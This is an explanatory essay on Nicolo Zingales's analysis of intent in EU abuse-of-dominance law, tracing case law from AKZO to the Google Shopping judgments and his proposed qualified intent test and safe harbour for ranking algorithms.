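# Nicolo Zingales on antitrust intent and algorithmic nudging

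## Intent in EU abuse-of-dominance law, as Zingales reads the cases

In *Antitrust intent in an age of algorithmic nudging* (2019), Nicolo Zingales examines what a dominant company must have known or intended before an authority can hold it liable under European competition law for an algorithm that steers users towards the company's own services. He was a lecturer in competition and information law at the University of Sussex when he wrote the 2018 conference draft, *Antitrust intent in the age of algorithmic nudging*. The final version appeared a year later in the *Journal of Antitrust Enforcement*. He was a professor in Rio de Janeiro by the time he wrote *Response to CMA consultation on competition algorithms consumer harm*, a submission to the British competition authority. His main example in the article is the European Commission's Google Shopping decision of 2017, but his argument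 starts with judgments from decades earlier about flour additives, milk cartons and shipping lines.

### Dominance, abuse and special responsibility

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) forbids companies from abusing a dominant position in all or a substantial part of the EU's internal market, where the abuse may affect trade between member states. Older judgments call this rule Article 86 or Article 82. A company is dominant when it can act largely without regard to its competitors, customers and consumers. A very large market share is normally enough to prove dominance, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has accepted 50% as very large.

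Dominance is lawful, but a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to impair competition by means other than competition on the merits. Competition on the merits means winning customers in ordinary ways, such as with a better product or a lower price. A dominant company may therefore have to refrain from practices that its smaller rivals can use freely. The European Commission, the main enforcer of Article 102, repeats this point in its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026).

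The standard definition of abuse comes from the 1979 judgment in Hoffmann-La Roche, where the Court called abuse an "objective concept". The Court defined it as behaviour that influences the structure of a market where the dominant company's presence has already weakened competition, and that hinders the remaining competition through "recourse to methods different from those which condition normal competition". Neither the treaty article nor this definition mentions the company's intent.

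### The dispute over incriminating documents

Companies nevertheless write down their aims in documents that competition authorities find. The American scholars Maurice Stucke and Marina Lao both favour using these documents, Stucke where the facts are ambiguous and Lao where the evidence of harm to competition is inconclusive. Lao wrote about the subject again, in relation to digital platforms, in a chapter of Equitable Growth's *Judging Big Tech* (2022). Supporters also argue that harm to innovation is hard to prove, so a court that ignores intent will let many guilty companies go.

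The best-known opponents of relying on intent are two American appeal judges, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook. Posner wrote in a 1986 judgment that all firms, including dominant ones, try to force their competitors off the market, and that this is the essence of competition. On that view, a manager's statement urging the firm to destroy a rival proves only that the firm competes hard. Posner also thought that intent to eliminate rivals was too easy to find in some companies' documents, and that legally sophisticated companies could hide it too easily.

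Zingales accepts these points for a legal system in which any hostile memo can establish guilt. He gives the example of a company that cuts its prices to ruin competitor A, unaware of a more efficient competitor B that will outlast the price cuts and take customers from both. The company's intent is clear, but it has no real chance of getting the result it wants. US law covers some uncompleted wrongs through the offences of attempt and conspiracy to monopolise. In the EU, as he reads the cases, a court may rely on subjective intent only where the conduct is likely enough to harm competition.

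That reply answers the objection about boasting, but it is less useful when a company's lawyers have taught employees to write nothing down. Zingales needs another concept of intent for those cases.

### Subjective and objective intent

Subjective intent, which Zingales calls "intention", is what the company actually knew or wanted, and the usual evidence is internal documents. Objective intent does not require such documents, because a court attributes it to the company based on what a reasonable firm making the same business decisions would have meant or foreseen. Several standard tests in competition law work this way: whether the conduct would have made economic sense without excluding rivals, whether the company sacrificed profit, and whether a rival with the same costs could have survived.

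Criminal lawyers also recognise an intermediate state of mind, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person does not aim at a consequence but sees a considerable chance of it and accepts it. Zingales distinguishes this from objective intent because proving it requires a court to establish what that particular person foresaw. Suppose a dominant company rewrites its supply contracts without considering its competitors at all. There is no *dolus eventualis*, because the company has not accepted any risk, but it may still have objective intent if a reasonable firm would have foreseen the harm. Zingales adds that the two will often coincide in practice, since managers probably foresaw a consequence that follows from plain economic logic.

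Zingales counts negligence as a type of intent. This is a broad use of the word, and EU legislation treats intention and negligence as alternatives. His claim that every abuse presupposes intent therefore amounts to a claim that the company was at least careless.

### Fault in an "objective" abuse

Zingales reads the Court's description of abuse as an "objective concept" as a point about causation and customers' consent, not motive. Lawyers commonly take the phrase to mean that an authority need not prove anything about the company's state of mind. But the Court was answering Hoffmann-La Roche, which had argued that a company commits an abuse only if it uses the economic power of its dominant position to bring the abuse about. On that argument, as Zingales explains more fully in the 2018 draft, exclusive dealing would not have been an abuse if customers had asked for it or received something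 in return. The European Commission still cites the same paragraph of the judgment for the point about causation, which suggests that Zingales has the context right.

His reading of Continental Can (1973) is less secure. The case concerned a takeover that practically eliminated competition in the products at issue. Zingales takes the Court to have held that abuse does not require fault in the sense of moral impropriety, and adds, "in other words, negligence suffices". But dropping the requirement of moral fault does not make negligence a condition of liability. He himself summarizes the ruling as saying that an authority need not prove an intention to harm competition if harm is the practical result. He then limits "practical result" to results that were likely and foreseeable, and that the company could have done something about.

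Article 23(2) of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's enforcement statute for competition law, requires the Commission to establish intention or negligence before it can impose a fine. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights recognised competition fines as criminal in nature, so the presumption of innocence applies. Zingales concludes that the Commission may fine a company only if the company knew, or should have known, of its anticompetitive conduct and had control over it. This bar is low. In *Tetra Pak International SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), the Court of First Instance treated an infringement as intentional if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was anticompetitive, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the law.

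Zingales goes further and argues that every abuse requires fault, whether or not a fine is imposed. He reasons that "recourse" to abnormal methods implies a choice, so purely accidental harm is not an abuse, such as harm from a clerical mistake or from a computer malfunction that the company could not reasonably have prevented or remedied. He cites VM Remonts (2016), a ruling under Article 101, the parallel ban on anticompetitive agreements. The Court held that a company can be liable for an outside contractor's acts if, among other possibilities, it could reasonably have foreseen them and was prepared to accept the risk. Zingales infers that a dominant company with solid organisational safeguards, such as a compliance programme, should escape liability.

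The support for this step is thin. As Zingales notes, the Court has not yet had to apply this model to Article 102. The word "recourse" is weak evidence, since his own footnote translates the original German as something closer to "by using". Article 23(2) is arguably evidence against his reading, because a separate fault condition for fines would be redundant if every infringement already involved fault. His five main cases all concern prices that somebody set or statements that somebody chose to make, so they leave open what happens when a machine goes wrong and nobody was careless.

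### The five cases

According to Zingales, subjective intent was integral to the finding of abuse in these five cases. He sorts them by the role intent played. In some, the conduct could have been either healthy or harmful competition, and intent resolved the ambiguity. In others, intent only corroborated what the conduct had already shown.

| Judgment | Conduct | Documents | Role of subjective intent, according to Zingales |
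|---|---|---|---|
| AKZO (1991) | Flour additives at below-cost prices for a rival's customers | Note comparing prices with the rival's; records of threats | Resolved an ambiguity |
| Tetra Pak II (1994) | Cartons at a loss in Italy | Board reports on financial sacrifices | Corroborated |
| Compagnie Maritime Belge (1996) | Selective price cuts by allied shipping lines | Papers on "getting rid of" a rival and on "fighting ships" | Resolved an ambiguity |
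| France Télécom (2007, appeal 2009) | Broadband at below-cost prices | Papers on "pre-emption" of the market | Resolved an ambiguity |
| AstraZeneca (2010) | Misleading statements to patent offices | Instructions on which dates to give | Corroborated |

The rule on predatory pricing, which governs three of the five, comes from the Court of Justice's *AKZO Chemie BV v Commission of the European Communities* (1991). AKZO, a Dutch chemicals group, and ECS, a small British competitor, both sold benzoyl peroxide, which is used to bleach flour and in the plastics industry. In late 1979 AKZO told ECS that unless it stayed out of plastics, AKZO would cut its flour-additive prices, below production cost if necessary, and bear an estimated loss of £250,000. The Court compared the prices that followed with AKZO's average variable cost, which covers only the costs that change with output, and its average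 total cost, which also includes fixed costs.

- A price below average variable cost is abusive. Every sale makes a loss, so the dominant company can have no interest in such a price except to eliminate competitors and raise prices later.
- A price above average variable cost but below average total cost is abusive if it forms part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

The accepted manuscript of Zingales's article mistakenly puts the first threshold at average total cost, which would make the plan requirement redundant.

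Most of AKZO's offers fell into the middle band, above variable cost but below total cost. In January 1981 it quoted Allied Mills, a large customer of ECS, £517.90 a tonne for one grade of benzoyl peroxide, against a variable cost of £298.30 and a total cost of £557.90. The Court therefore needed evidence of a plan to eliminate a competitor. It found this partly in a note by an AKZO representative, which showed that AKZO had calculated its prices to come out well below those of ECS. A company that wanted only the order would have cut its price no further than necessary. The case supports Zingales's argument well because the Court inferred intent more from prices than from hostile language.

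The documents mattered less in Tetra Pak II. Tetra Pak had sold its Tetra Rex cartons in Italy at a loss for seven years. From 1976 to 1981 the price did not even cover variable costs, with gross margins between −9.8% and −33.8%, and the Court of First Instance held that this alone was sufficient evidence of a policy of eviction. For 1982 the court required eliminatory intent, which it inferred almost entirely from pricing data: the duration and scale of the losses, the resale of imported cartons at 10 to 34% less than Tetra Pak had paid for them, and Italian prices at least 20% below those in other member states. Reports of the Italian subsidiary's board, which mentioned the need for "major financial sacrifices", were merely "consistent" with this evidence and served as corroboration.

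Compagnie Maritime Belge belonged to a liner conference, an alliance of shipping lines. The conference matched the prices of an independent competitor, G&C, on selected sailings and kept its own prices high elsewhere. Because this fitted none of the recognised types of abuse, the Commission relied on internal papers about "getting rid of" G&C and on the phrase "fighting ships", which the shipping trade understood to mean this practice.

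In internal documents, France Télécom wrote of "pre-emption" of the market for ADSL, an early form of broadband. The company dismissed the wording as informal and unconsidered, part of an internal discussion. The Court of First Instance read it together with other documents, which showed that the company knew its competitors could not sustain unprofitable prices at high volumes, and that AOL could not enter the market at those prices and stay profitable. On appeal, France Télécom argued that a plan must be proved by "objective factors". The Court of Justice agreed, and gave the company's internal documents as an example.

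AstraZeneca gave patent offices misleading dates to obtain certificates that prolong the protection of a medicine, omeprazole. The General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance) held that an authority need not prove bad faith, though intention is still relevant. The test was whether the statements could lead officials to wrongly create obstacles to competition. The court added that AstraZeneca, given its special responsibility, should "at the very least" have told the authorities of any error. Zingales reads this as a general duty of care whose breach allows a court to infer objective intent, but he concedes that the judges did not say explicitly whether negligence was enough.

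### Two principles and how they hold up

Zingales draws two principles from these cases. First, subjective intent can support a finding of abuse, but it is never enough without likely effects on competition, and it cannot override contrary evidence. Second, when intent is used to resolve an ambiguity, it must rest on "objective factors", by which he means evidence that would lead practically everyone to the same inference. If the wording of the evidence leaves reasonable doubt, it can count only alongside other indications.

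Compagnie Maritime Belge is hard to reconcile with the requirement of likely effects. The shipping lines pointed out that the market share of their competitor G&C had grown during their campaign against it. The Court of First Instance replied that when a dominant company actually carries out a practice aimed at removing a competitor, the practice can't escape being an abuse just because it failed. Zingales thinks this is too broad, and would confine abuse "by object" to practices that experience and economics have shown to be harmful.

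A narrower reading is possible, because a campaign that failed may still have been likely to succeed when it began. Later law tends to support this reading. Citing the 2023 Unilever Italia judgment, the European Commission accepts that a practice that is never implemented is not an abuse and that exclusionary effects must be more than hypothetical, so intent alone is not enough. But nobody has to prove that a rival was actually harmed, and conduct is assessed in the circumstances at the time, so a failed attempt can still be an abuse. This test is close to Zingales's principle but less demanding, because conduct need only be "capable of" excluding rivals, not "likely to" do so.

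In two areas the authority need not prove effects separately. One is the middle band of the AKZO rule, where proof of a plan is enough to establish that prices in that band are abusive. Zingales can answer that such prices already make harm sufficiently likely. The other is conduct that the European Commission regards as harmful by nature, such as paying customers to postpone sales of a particular competitor's product. The EU courts have not yet decided whether a company can escape liability by proving that such conduct could not have excluded anyone. Conduct in this category typically has no economic interest for the company except to restrict competition. That is objective intent in Zingales's sense, and a hostile memo would not by itself move ordinary conduct into this category.

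The courts have also returned to intent in general terms. The Commission cites Tomra (2012), Servizio Elettrico Nazionale (2022), a dispute involving information about customers in a protected market, and Unilever Italia for the proposition that an authority need not show an intention to distort competition. It cites the last two, with Generics (UK) (2020), for the point that evidence of such an intention is still relevant. The Court also said in Tomra that a company's intention to compete on the merits, even if established, does not disprove an abuse. Intent can therefore count against the company but is no defence, as Zingales described. These rulings make his close reading of Hoffmann-La Roche matter less. Whatever the Court had in mind in 1979, the objective nature of abuse is now the reason why nobody has to prove intention. But a rule that does not require intention leaves open whether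 a company can commit an abuse without even being negligent.

Zingales's principle about "objective factors" has weaker support in the cases. The Court of Justice used the phrase in France Télécom but then applied it to internal papers whose meaning the parties disputed, so it excludes little. Zingales devised the test of near-universal agreement himself, and he does not apply it entirely consistently. He classes the term "fighting ships" as objective evidence, yet says it would leave room for doubt if it were the only proof.

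### From the 2009 Guidance Paper to the 2026 Guidelines

When Zingales wrote, the Commission's general statement on the subject was its 2009 Guidance Paper. It set out enforcement priorities, or how the Commission decides whether to pursue a case, and there were no guidelines on Article 102 itself (Akman, Fumagalli and Motta, 2025). Paragraph 20 allowed the Commission to rely on "direct evidence" that a company meant to shut out its rivals, for example a detailed plan for keeping newcomers out of a market, or a concrete threat. It added that such evidence may help interpret the company's conduct.

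Zingales objected to the words "direct" and "interpreting" in paragraph 20. Nobody had defined "direct", so a national court might read it narrowly and let guilty companies off. He thought "interpreting" was too loose. Even if a company had an apparently good reason for refusing to supply a rival, an authority might rest its whole case on a document in which the chief executive gave a different, anticompetitive reason.

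The European Commission has now replaced the Guidance Paper. According to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026), it published draft Guidelines on 1 August 2024, consulted the public until the end of October, and adopted the final version on 3 September 2026. The law firm White & Case, in *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines on exclusionary abuses*, says the final Guidelines rely less on presumptions than the draft but do not return to the Guidance Paper's more economic approach. The Guidelines bind only the Commission, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority noted in *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026), though national courts and authorities may follow them. The EU courts remain free to interpret Article 102 differently.

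The new Guidelines resolve the first of Zingales's concerns about intent. For prices in AKZO's middle band, the European Commission accepts direct evidence of a plan (emails, presentations, minutes, threats to competitors), indirect evidence (the duration, scale and targeting of the below-cost sales), or both, if it is "sound and consistent". The judges took the same approach in Tetra Pak II. The Guidelines do not use Zingales's distinction between subjective and objective evidence.

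Zingales's other worry still applies in part. The Guidelines have no direct equivalent of the phrase about interpreting conduct, but they say evidence of intent can help to show that conduct departs from competition on the merits. They also list it among the factors that may bear on whether conduct is capable of excluding rivals. This second use is odd, because wanting to exclude a competitor does not make a company more able to do it. A company's papers can be good evidence of capability when they record what well-informed managers expected to happen, as France Télécom's did about AOL. A chief executive's wish alone is not evidence of that kind, but the Guidelines do not distinguish wishes from expectations.

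## The Google Shopping decision of 2017, his criticism and the courts' answer

On 27 June 2017 the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominant position in general web search by favouring its own comparison shopping service, and fined the company €2,424,495,000. Zingales regards this as the first decision to apply the theory of leveraging to the design of algorithms. Leveraging means that a company uses its power in one market to gain ground in another. He criticised the decision in 2019, before the EU courts had ruled. Google then lost almost completely, first in the General Court (*Judgment of the General Court*, 2021) and then in the Court of Justice (*Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)*, 2024).

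### How Google favoured its own service

A comparison shopping service gathers offers from online shops so that users can compare them, but sells nothing itself. Google launched such a service, Froogle, in the United States at the end of 2002 and in parts of Europe about two years later. From 2007 it called the service Product Search, and later Google Shopping. Rivals such as Kelkoo and Twenga got a large share of their visitors from Google's general results pages.

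The Commission objected to the combination of two practices. First, Google showed its own results in a box with pictures and prices. The early version of the box, the Product Universal, usually appeared above the ordinary results or level with the first of them. The Shopping Unit, which replaced it in 2013, always appeared above them.

Second, rival services could appear only as plain blue links among the ordinary results, where Google's "adjustment" algorithms could push them down. One of these, Panda, tended to demote sites with little original content, which was common among comparison services. In the UK, Germany, France, Italy and Spain, rivals' visibility peaked around the turn of 2011, dropped suddenly after Google launched Panda, and never recovered. Google's own service had many of the same features, but Google did not apply Panda to it. Google produced its natural product results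 with separate algorithms, from a database that sellers supplied.

The Commission found that the first ten search results receive about 95% of clicks, and that users concentrate on the first three to five. Studies by Microsoft showed that a link's position strongly affects how often people click it, regardless of the page's relevance. According to a Commission statement in EU Reporter's *Antitrust* (2021), Google's rivals appeared on page four or lower.

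Traffic from Google's results pages to almost all rival services fell in each of the 13 countries concerned. In the UK, Germany and France, the losses were significant overall from 2011, though some rivals had reported earlier losses. Traffic to Google's own service rose significantly from January 2008 in the UK and Germany and from October 2010 in France, when Google launched the Product Universal there. This timing suggests that the Product Universal explains much of Google's gain and that the demotions explain much of its rivals' loss.

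Zingales calls this nudging because Google's design choices systematically directed consumers towards its own service. Users could still scroll down, open the second page or go straight to a rival's site. But they tend to assume that the most visible results are the most relevant, so changing the order of results can alter what most people choose.

### The internal documents

The Commission also had evidence of what Google's staff were thinking. The engineering director responsible for Froogle wrote that "Froogle stinks". He warned that without special treatment, Google's search engine might not collect Froogle's pages, index them or rank them highly. According to another internal email, the aim of the Product Universal's placement was to "dramatically increase traffic".

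Zingales finds the Froogle message very convincing as proof of a general plan to favour Google's own service, but he doubts that it proves fault in the particular acts the Commission held against the company, namely choosing certain ranking criteria and exempting its own service from certain penalties. For those acts, he argues, the Commission had to show that Google had breached a duty of care. Instead, it relied on evidence that Google wanted to favour itself, where it should have shown objective intent to eliminate competitors.

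He has a point about the demotions. The message presumably dates from before Google dropped the Froogle name, several years before Panda, so it cannot show what Google expected Panda to do to rivals. The message is better evidence about the exemption. If Google's engineers knew that its service would do badly under the ordinary ranking rules, the decision to exempt it does not look like an oversight.

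### Was fault "nowhere to be seen"?

In the decision, the Commission wrote that Article 102 prohibits an abuse "irrespective of any fault". Zingales complains that it never identified the duty of care that Google had breached. He writes that intention and negligence are "nowhere to be seen" where the Commission explains why Google is liable for what its algorithms produced. The closest he finds is a remark that Google did not adequately tell users that it ranked the Product Universal by a different mechanism, though Google had labelled the results "sponsored". He concludes that a dominant company is in effect strictly liable for any anticompetitive results of an algorithm that it develops or uses. This worries him because designers often cannot foresee everything an algorithm will do, especially when it learns from experience.

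This fairly describes the part of the decision on liability, but is misleading about the decision as a whole. In the section on fines (recitals 723 to 729), which Zingales does not discuss, the Commission addressed intention and negligence, as the law required before it could impose a fine. It stated that Google could not have been unaware that it was dominant or that its conduct was an abuse, mainly because leveraging was a well-established form of abuse and because in March 2013 the Commission had sent Google a preliminary assessment explaining the problem.

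The General Court found both reasons insufficient. Each precedent the Commission cited concerned a specific practice unlike Google's, such as tied sales or predatory pricing, and extending dominance into a neighbouring market is not in itself abusive. Two years earlier, Zingales had criticised the Commission's use of most of these precedents. The 2013 assessment could not establish what Google knew before receiving it, and in seven of the 13 countries the infringement had already begun by then.

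The General Court then gave its own reasons, which did not include the Froogle message. Google knew that it was dominant, knew how much comparison services relied on its results pages for traffic, and favoured its own service on those pages. It therefore "must have known" that it was undermining equality of opportunity and that its conduct could drive competitors out. The court held that the infringement was intentional from the start, even though the Commission had not proved a genuine intention to exclude rivals or a strategy for doing so.

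Zingales had endorsed the legal scholar Magali Eben's argument that a fine for a new type of abuse conflicts with legal certainty. The General Court held that judges may clarify the law case by case, as long as the result was reasonably foreseeable at the time, and found that it was in Google's case.

The General Court also took the finding of intention into account when it reviewed the fine. The Commission had based the fine on 10% of the relevant annual revenue, but the court thought the Commission had not adequately explained that percentage and assessed the gravity of the infringement afresh. Intention supported a higher percentage, but Google had not concealed its conduct and the Commission had failed to prove an abuse in the market for general search, which both supported a lower one. The court arrived at 10% again and left the fine unchanged.

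For fines, the courts have largely answered the charge of strict liability, though the standard of knowledge is easy to meet. One weakness in the finding of intention is that the General Court relied partly on its view that there was something abnormal about a search engine favouring its own results. The Court of Justice later held that this reasoning did not come from the Commission's decision and was not needed to uphold it. Google did not raise the fine or the finding of intention in its second appeal, so the Court of Justice never reviewed either.

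Neither court required fault in each design choice, and it is hard to see why they should have. The Commission did not object to the box or the demotions separately, so requiring fault in each would mean looking for carelessness in acts that were lawful on their own. Google had to foresee the effect of combining them, and the General Court found, roughly, that it must have known that effect.

The final judgment does not support Zingales's wider claim that every abuse requires fault, even when there is no fine. The Court of Justice said that an authority must normally prove that a company used methods outside competition on the merits and that this had an actual or potential exclusionary effect. It did not list fault among these requirements. But Google had built and placed the boxes deliberately, so the case was a poor test of what should happen when self-learning software starts to favour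 its owner without anyone having planned or expected it.

### The Bronner dispute

Google's main legal defence rested on Bronner, a 1998 judgment about when a dominant company must share its facilities with a competitor. Under Bronner, refusing access is an abuse only if the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company seeking access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Google argued that the Commission was in effect ordering it to let rivals into its boxes, and therefore had to prove all three conditions.

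Zingales uses the Bronner conditions as an analogy and says explicitly that he is not calling for them to be applied. A dominant company that offers everyone the same terms may still be refusing to supply, but only if specific conditions are met. He argues that an algorithm that applies the same rules to everyone but hurts competitors should likewise be unlawful only if it meets requirements that serve as a proxy for consumer harm. He also thinks the Commission overlooked a better legal basis, the ban on discrimination in Article 102(c). In Irish Sugar, one of the cases the Commission cited, the dominant company had granted or withheld rebates depending on whether wholesale customers competed with it in the retail market.

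Both courts rejected Google's defence. The General Court thought that a refusal of access in the Bronner sense had to be express, whereas Google had actively discriminated. The Court of Justice reasoned more simply that the Bronner conditions protect a company that has built something for its own use from being forced to do business with a competitor. Google already allowed rival services onto its results pages, but on discriminatory terms. The boxes were part of those pages and not a separate facility, so the strict conditions did not apply. The Court of Justice saw no need to decide whether the General Court's other reasons were correct.

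Google reasonably replied that every refusal to supply is also a difference in treatment, because the owner keeps the asset for itself. Much then depends on whether the "facility" is the results page or the box. The second practice, demoting rivals among the ordinary results, makes the courts' view more convincing, because it has nothing to do with access to a box and the Commission's case depended on it as well as on the display.

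The courts eventually described the abuse as an independent form of leveraging through discrimination. This is close to what Zingales had suggested, although the Court of Justice did not rely on Article 102(c). The courts' description gives companies a clearer idea of the type of abuse than the Commission had provided, but no clearer idea of how much discrimination is too much.

### The missing threshold

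According to Zingales, the central problem was that the Commission set no threshold of materiality, the point at which different treatment becomes serious enough to be unlawful. In his view, this left open whether Google could show one of two equivalent products on page 1 of the results and the other on page 2, or always show Google Shopping on the first page but not necessarily near the top. The Commission needed to show only that conduct was capable of restricting competition, and it had also banned any future conduct with an "equivalent object or effect". He feared that a theoretical possibility of favouring Google's services would be enough to make conduct unlawful.

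Commentators disagreed about how far the 2021 judgment went. PYMNTS's *The General Court in Case T‑612/17, Google Shopping* objected that the judges had extended a principle of equal treatment from cases about public bodies to other dominant companies, and had treated Google's conduct as inherently suspicious. Clifford Chance's *The Google Shopping European Court judgment and its wider implications* (2021) considered the ruling specific to its facts and warned against reading it as a broad ban on self-preferencing, though the firm expected the ruling to embolden authorities to try new theories of harm.

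The Court of Justice came down on the side of the narrower reading in 2024. It stated that a dominant company does not, as a general rule, depart from competition on the merits merely by treating its own products more favourably than those of its competitors. Google had done so because of three circumstances:

- Comparison services needed traffic from Google. More visitors made a service more useful and attracted more merchants, so losing them could start a decline that ended in leaving the market.
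- Users concentrated on the first few results and took visibility as a sign of relevance.
- Rivals could not effectively replace the lost visitors through advertisements, apps, social networks or other search engines.

Together these showed that Google's service succeeded because of its placement and not its merits. They also serve much of the purpose of the threshold Zingales wanted. All three were already in the Commission's decision, so he overstated his case when he wrote that the decision offered no guiding principle. But the Commission had not presented them as limits on liability, and the General Court had to read two recitals together to find a proper explanation of why the conduct fell outside competition on the merits.

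The courts also required an authority to show, with specific, tangible evidence, that the conduct is at least capable of excluding competitors. In the comparison shopping markets, the changes in traffic provided that evidence. The potential effects were that rival services might close and innovation might suffer. For general search, the General Court thought the Commission's reasoning too imprecise to establish even potential effects, and annulled that part of the decision.

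This narrows the objection considerably but does not fully answer it. There is still no threshold of favouring below which a company is safe, and the Court of Justice did not require the Commission to test whether Google's conduct could have excluded an equally efficient competitor.

Google had also submitted two studies indicating that removing the boxes hardly changed rivals' traffic. The judges held that a proper comparison would have to remove the demotions too, since the abuse consisted of both. That is logical, but it is difficult for designers, because a company can be liable for the joint effect of two changes without anyone establishing how much harm either one caused.

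The judgments partly answer Zingales's two questions. A single gap between page 1 and page 2 would not be unlawful without circumstances like the three above. Persistently placing rivals on page 2 because they are rivals would carry much more legal risk for a company like Google, since page 2 gets so few clicks. The courts did not have to decide whether a guaranteed place on the first page would be unlawful, which probably depends on how high the place is.

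### Equal treatment and uniform criteria

The Commission gave Google 90 days to end the infringement. Google could choose how to comply, but it had to use the same processes and methods to position and display competitors' services as it used for its own. The requirement covered every element that affects a result's visibility, triggering, ranking or graphical format. Zingales expected Google to find a workable compromise, but doubted that so general a duty would give much guidance as the technology changed.

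From 28 September 2017, Google ran its shopping business as a separate entity and let other comparison services bid for places in the Shopping Unit. Zingales cites a January 2018 report by the analytics company Searchmetrics that Google still held as many as 99% of those places. The law firm Hausfeld argued in *EU Shopping judgment* that the 2021 ruling had removed the conceptual basis of this arrangement and that Google would have to change it fundamentally.

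The disagreement is about whether rivals need only an equal right to bid, which an auction gives them, or equal visibility. The General Court read the decision as requiring that rivals be as visible as Google's own service, and that wording favours Hausfeld. But the appeals concerned the Commission's decision, not the auction that followed, so the 2024 judgment did not settle whether the auction was good enough.

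Zingales suspected that the Commission might find an abuse even if Google had applied Panda to every comparison service, including its own, and rivals had still lost most of their traffic. The Commission had said that it did not object to "certain relevance standards", and he inferred that it might object to others. The word "certain" is weak support for that inference. The General Court took the same passage to mean that the Commission did not object to Google's selection criteria as such, only to Google's failure to apply them to its own service.

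The Court of Justice likewise found discrimination because Google treated results differently according to their origin rather than their content. The courts therefore did not condemn applying one rule to everyone in this case, but they did not declare such rules lawful in general either. A company could choose a neutral-looking rule because it knows the rule will hurt its rivals most. In Google Shopping, the difference in treatment was visible on the results page. With a uniform rule there would be no such difference, so a court would have much more reason to ask what the company knew or wanted when it chose the rule.

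## The 2019 proposals: a qualified intent test and a safe harbour

In 2019, Zingales proposed two ways to decide when a dominant company should be liable for what its algorithm does. The first, which he had already suggested in his 2018 draft, is a "qualified intent" test that limits when a company's state of mind can count against it. The second is a safe harbour for companies that test their algorithms and answer complaints about them.

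### Why algorithms change the question of intent

A dominant platform has more data than its rivals, its customers or the competition authority, and may predict the effects of a change much better than they can. Objective intent depends on what a reasonable firm would have foreseen, so it may be too lenient towards a company that foresaw more. Zingales therefore sees a case for relying more on subjective intent, which is also easier to prove now that companies keep more records.

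Developers cannot foresee every anticompetitive effect, and Zingales thinks that expecting them to would hold back useful algorithms. Companies whose algorithms cause trouble tend to say the processing was too complex to predict, but he would still require them to explain automated decisions, as EU data protection law does.

A test based on what the particular company knew can in principle expect more of a platform than of an ordinary firm because of its superior foresight, while still making allowances for unpredictable software.

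### The qualified intent test

The structure of the test comes from a rule about jurisdiction. EU competition law can apply to conduct outside the EU if that conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect inside it. The Court of Justice endorsed this "qualified effects" test in Intel (2017), where the dispute over jurisdiction concerned the chipmaker's dealings with the Chinese computer company Lenovo. Zingales adapts its three conditions to intent:

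- **Foreseeable.** The company knew that the anticompetitive outcome would follow, or acted in reckless disregard of it.
- **Immediate.** The outcome does not depend on competitors or consumers doing something that departs from the status quo.
- **Substantial.** On the whole body of evidence, the facts made the outcome more likely than not.

The immediacy requirement allows for some action by other people. A company remains responsible for a third party's intervention if the intervention was a foreseeable risk and the company could not have been unaware of the consequences. For example, users who click on the top results, as they always do, would not break the chain of causation.

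The third condition uses "substantial" differently from Intel. There, the word described the effect of Intel's whole strategy, which the Court refused to split into separate acts. In Zingales's version it describes probability, so the test sets no minimum size for the harm. A near-certain but small disadvantage could satisfy it, if that counts as an anticompetitive outcome, while a one-in-three chance of eliminating every rival could not. This is a strange result, because the proposal was meant to supply a limit that Zingales found missing in Google Shopping.

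Zingales changes the fault standard from "knowledge or negligence" to "knowledge or reckless disregard", which he describes as a subtle change. It makes the inquiry subjective, and he argues that authorities could then take a dominant firm's superior knowledge into account. But knowledge was already sufficient under the old standard, so the main effect of dropping negligence is that more companies escape liability. Few companies would be liable only under the new standard. One might be a platform that went ahead despite a serious risk that its own data revealed but an ordinary firm could not have seen. The unpredictability of learning systems is a better argument for the change, since a higher standard protects designers who make honest mistakes.

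### The safe harbour

The safe harbour is modelled on Article 14 of the E-commerce Directive of 2000. Under that article, a company hosting other people's content was not liable for illegal material if it did not know about the material and removed it quickly after finding out. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, now contains this rule. The Court of Justice limited the protection to services of a "mere technical, automatic and passive nature", whose providers neither know about nor control the material.

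Zingales would draw a similar line for rankings. Results would count as active conduct if they were a foreseeable consequence of the company's design choices, and as passive if the system generated them without the company's knowledge or control. To be free from antitrust liability for an algorithm's results, a company would have to do the following:

- Test the algorithm for bias against different classes of market players before using it, keep records for inspection, and have a plan for reducing the risks. The procedure could also set a level of adverse impact at which the company must change its criteria.
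- Run a "notice and explanation" procedure, through which a business that considers itself harmed can complain and receive a timely explanation.
- Accept independent dispute resolution. If the explanation does not satisfy the business, an independent body could order the company to adjust the ranking, decide who pays the costs, and penalise baseless complaints.

A company that did all this could still lose its protection if it knew of facts that made the harm apparent, even if nobody had complained. Zingales takes this from L'Oréal v eBay (2011), where the Court inferred knowledge from facts that would have alerted a "diligent economic operator".

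Zingales prefers an independent body to a court or competition authority because it could act faster. In Google Shopping, the European Commission received the complaints in November 2009 and issued its decision in June 2017.

The analogy with hosting is weak because a platform designs its own ranking, whereas a host's illegal material comes from its users. In L'Oréal v eBay itself, the Court denied protection to a marketplace that optimises the presentation of particular offers or promotes them. Zingales's other precedent, Huawei v ZTE (2015), is more useful. There the Court held that the owner of a patent essential to a technical standard does not abuse a dominant position by seeking an injunction if it has first followed a set procedure. The Court can therefore create a safe harbour by interpreting Article 102. Legislators would find this harder, because Article 102, unlike Article 101,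 has no provision for exemptions, and ordinary legislation cannot override the Treaty.

The strength of the protection is also unclear. Zingales sometimes writes of immunity and sometimes of a "presumption of legality", which an authority could probably rebut. He leaves the exact standard of care for later work and refers to industry due diligence. Google is so dominant in general search that an industry standard there could be Google's own practice.

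Zingales concedes that complaints are too expensive to manage and adjudicate to be the only remedy, which is one reason he adds testing. He answers the objection that the whole scheme would burden companies by saying that they can use the same staff and expertise elsewhere, for example in content moderation, and to some extent already do. This is plausible for handling complaints but less so for testing, because people who remove illegal posts do not necessarily know how to measure the effect of a ranking change on competing sellers.

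### The burden of proof and Dogan's four approaches

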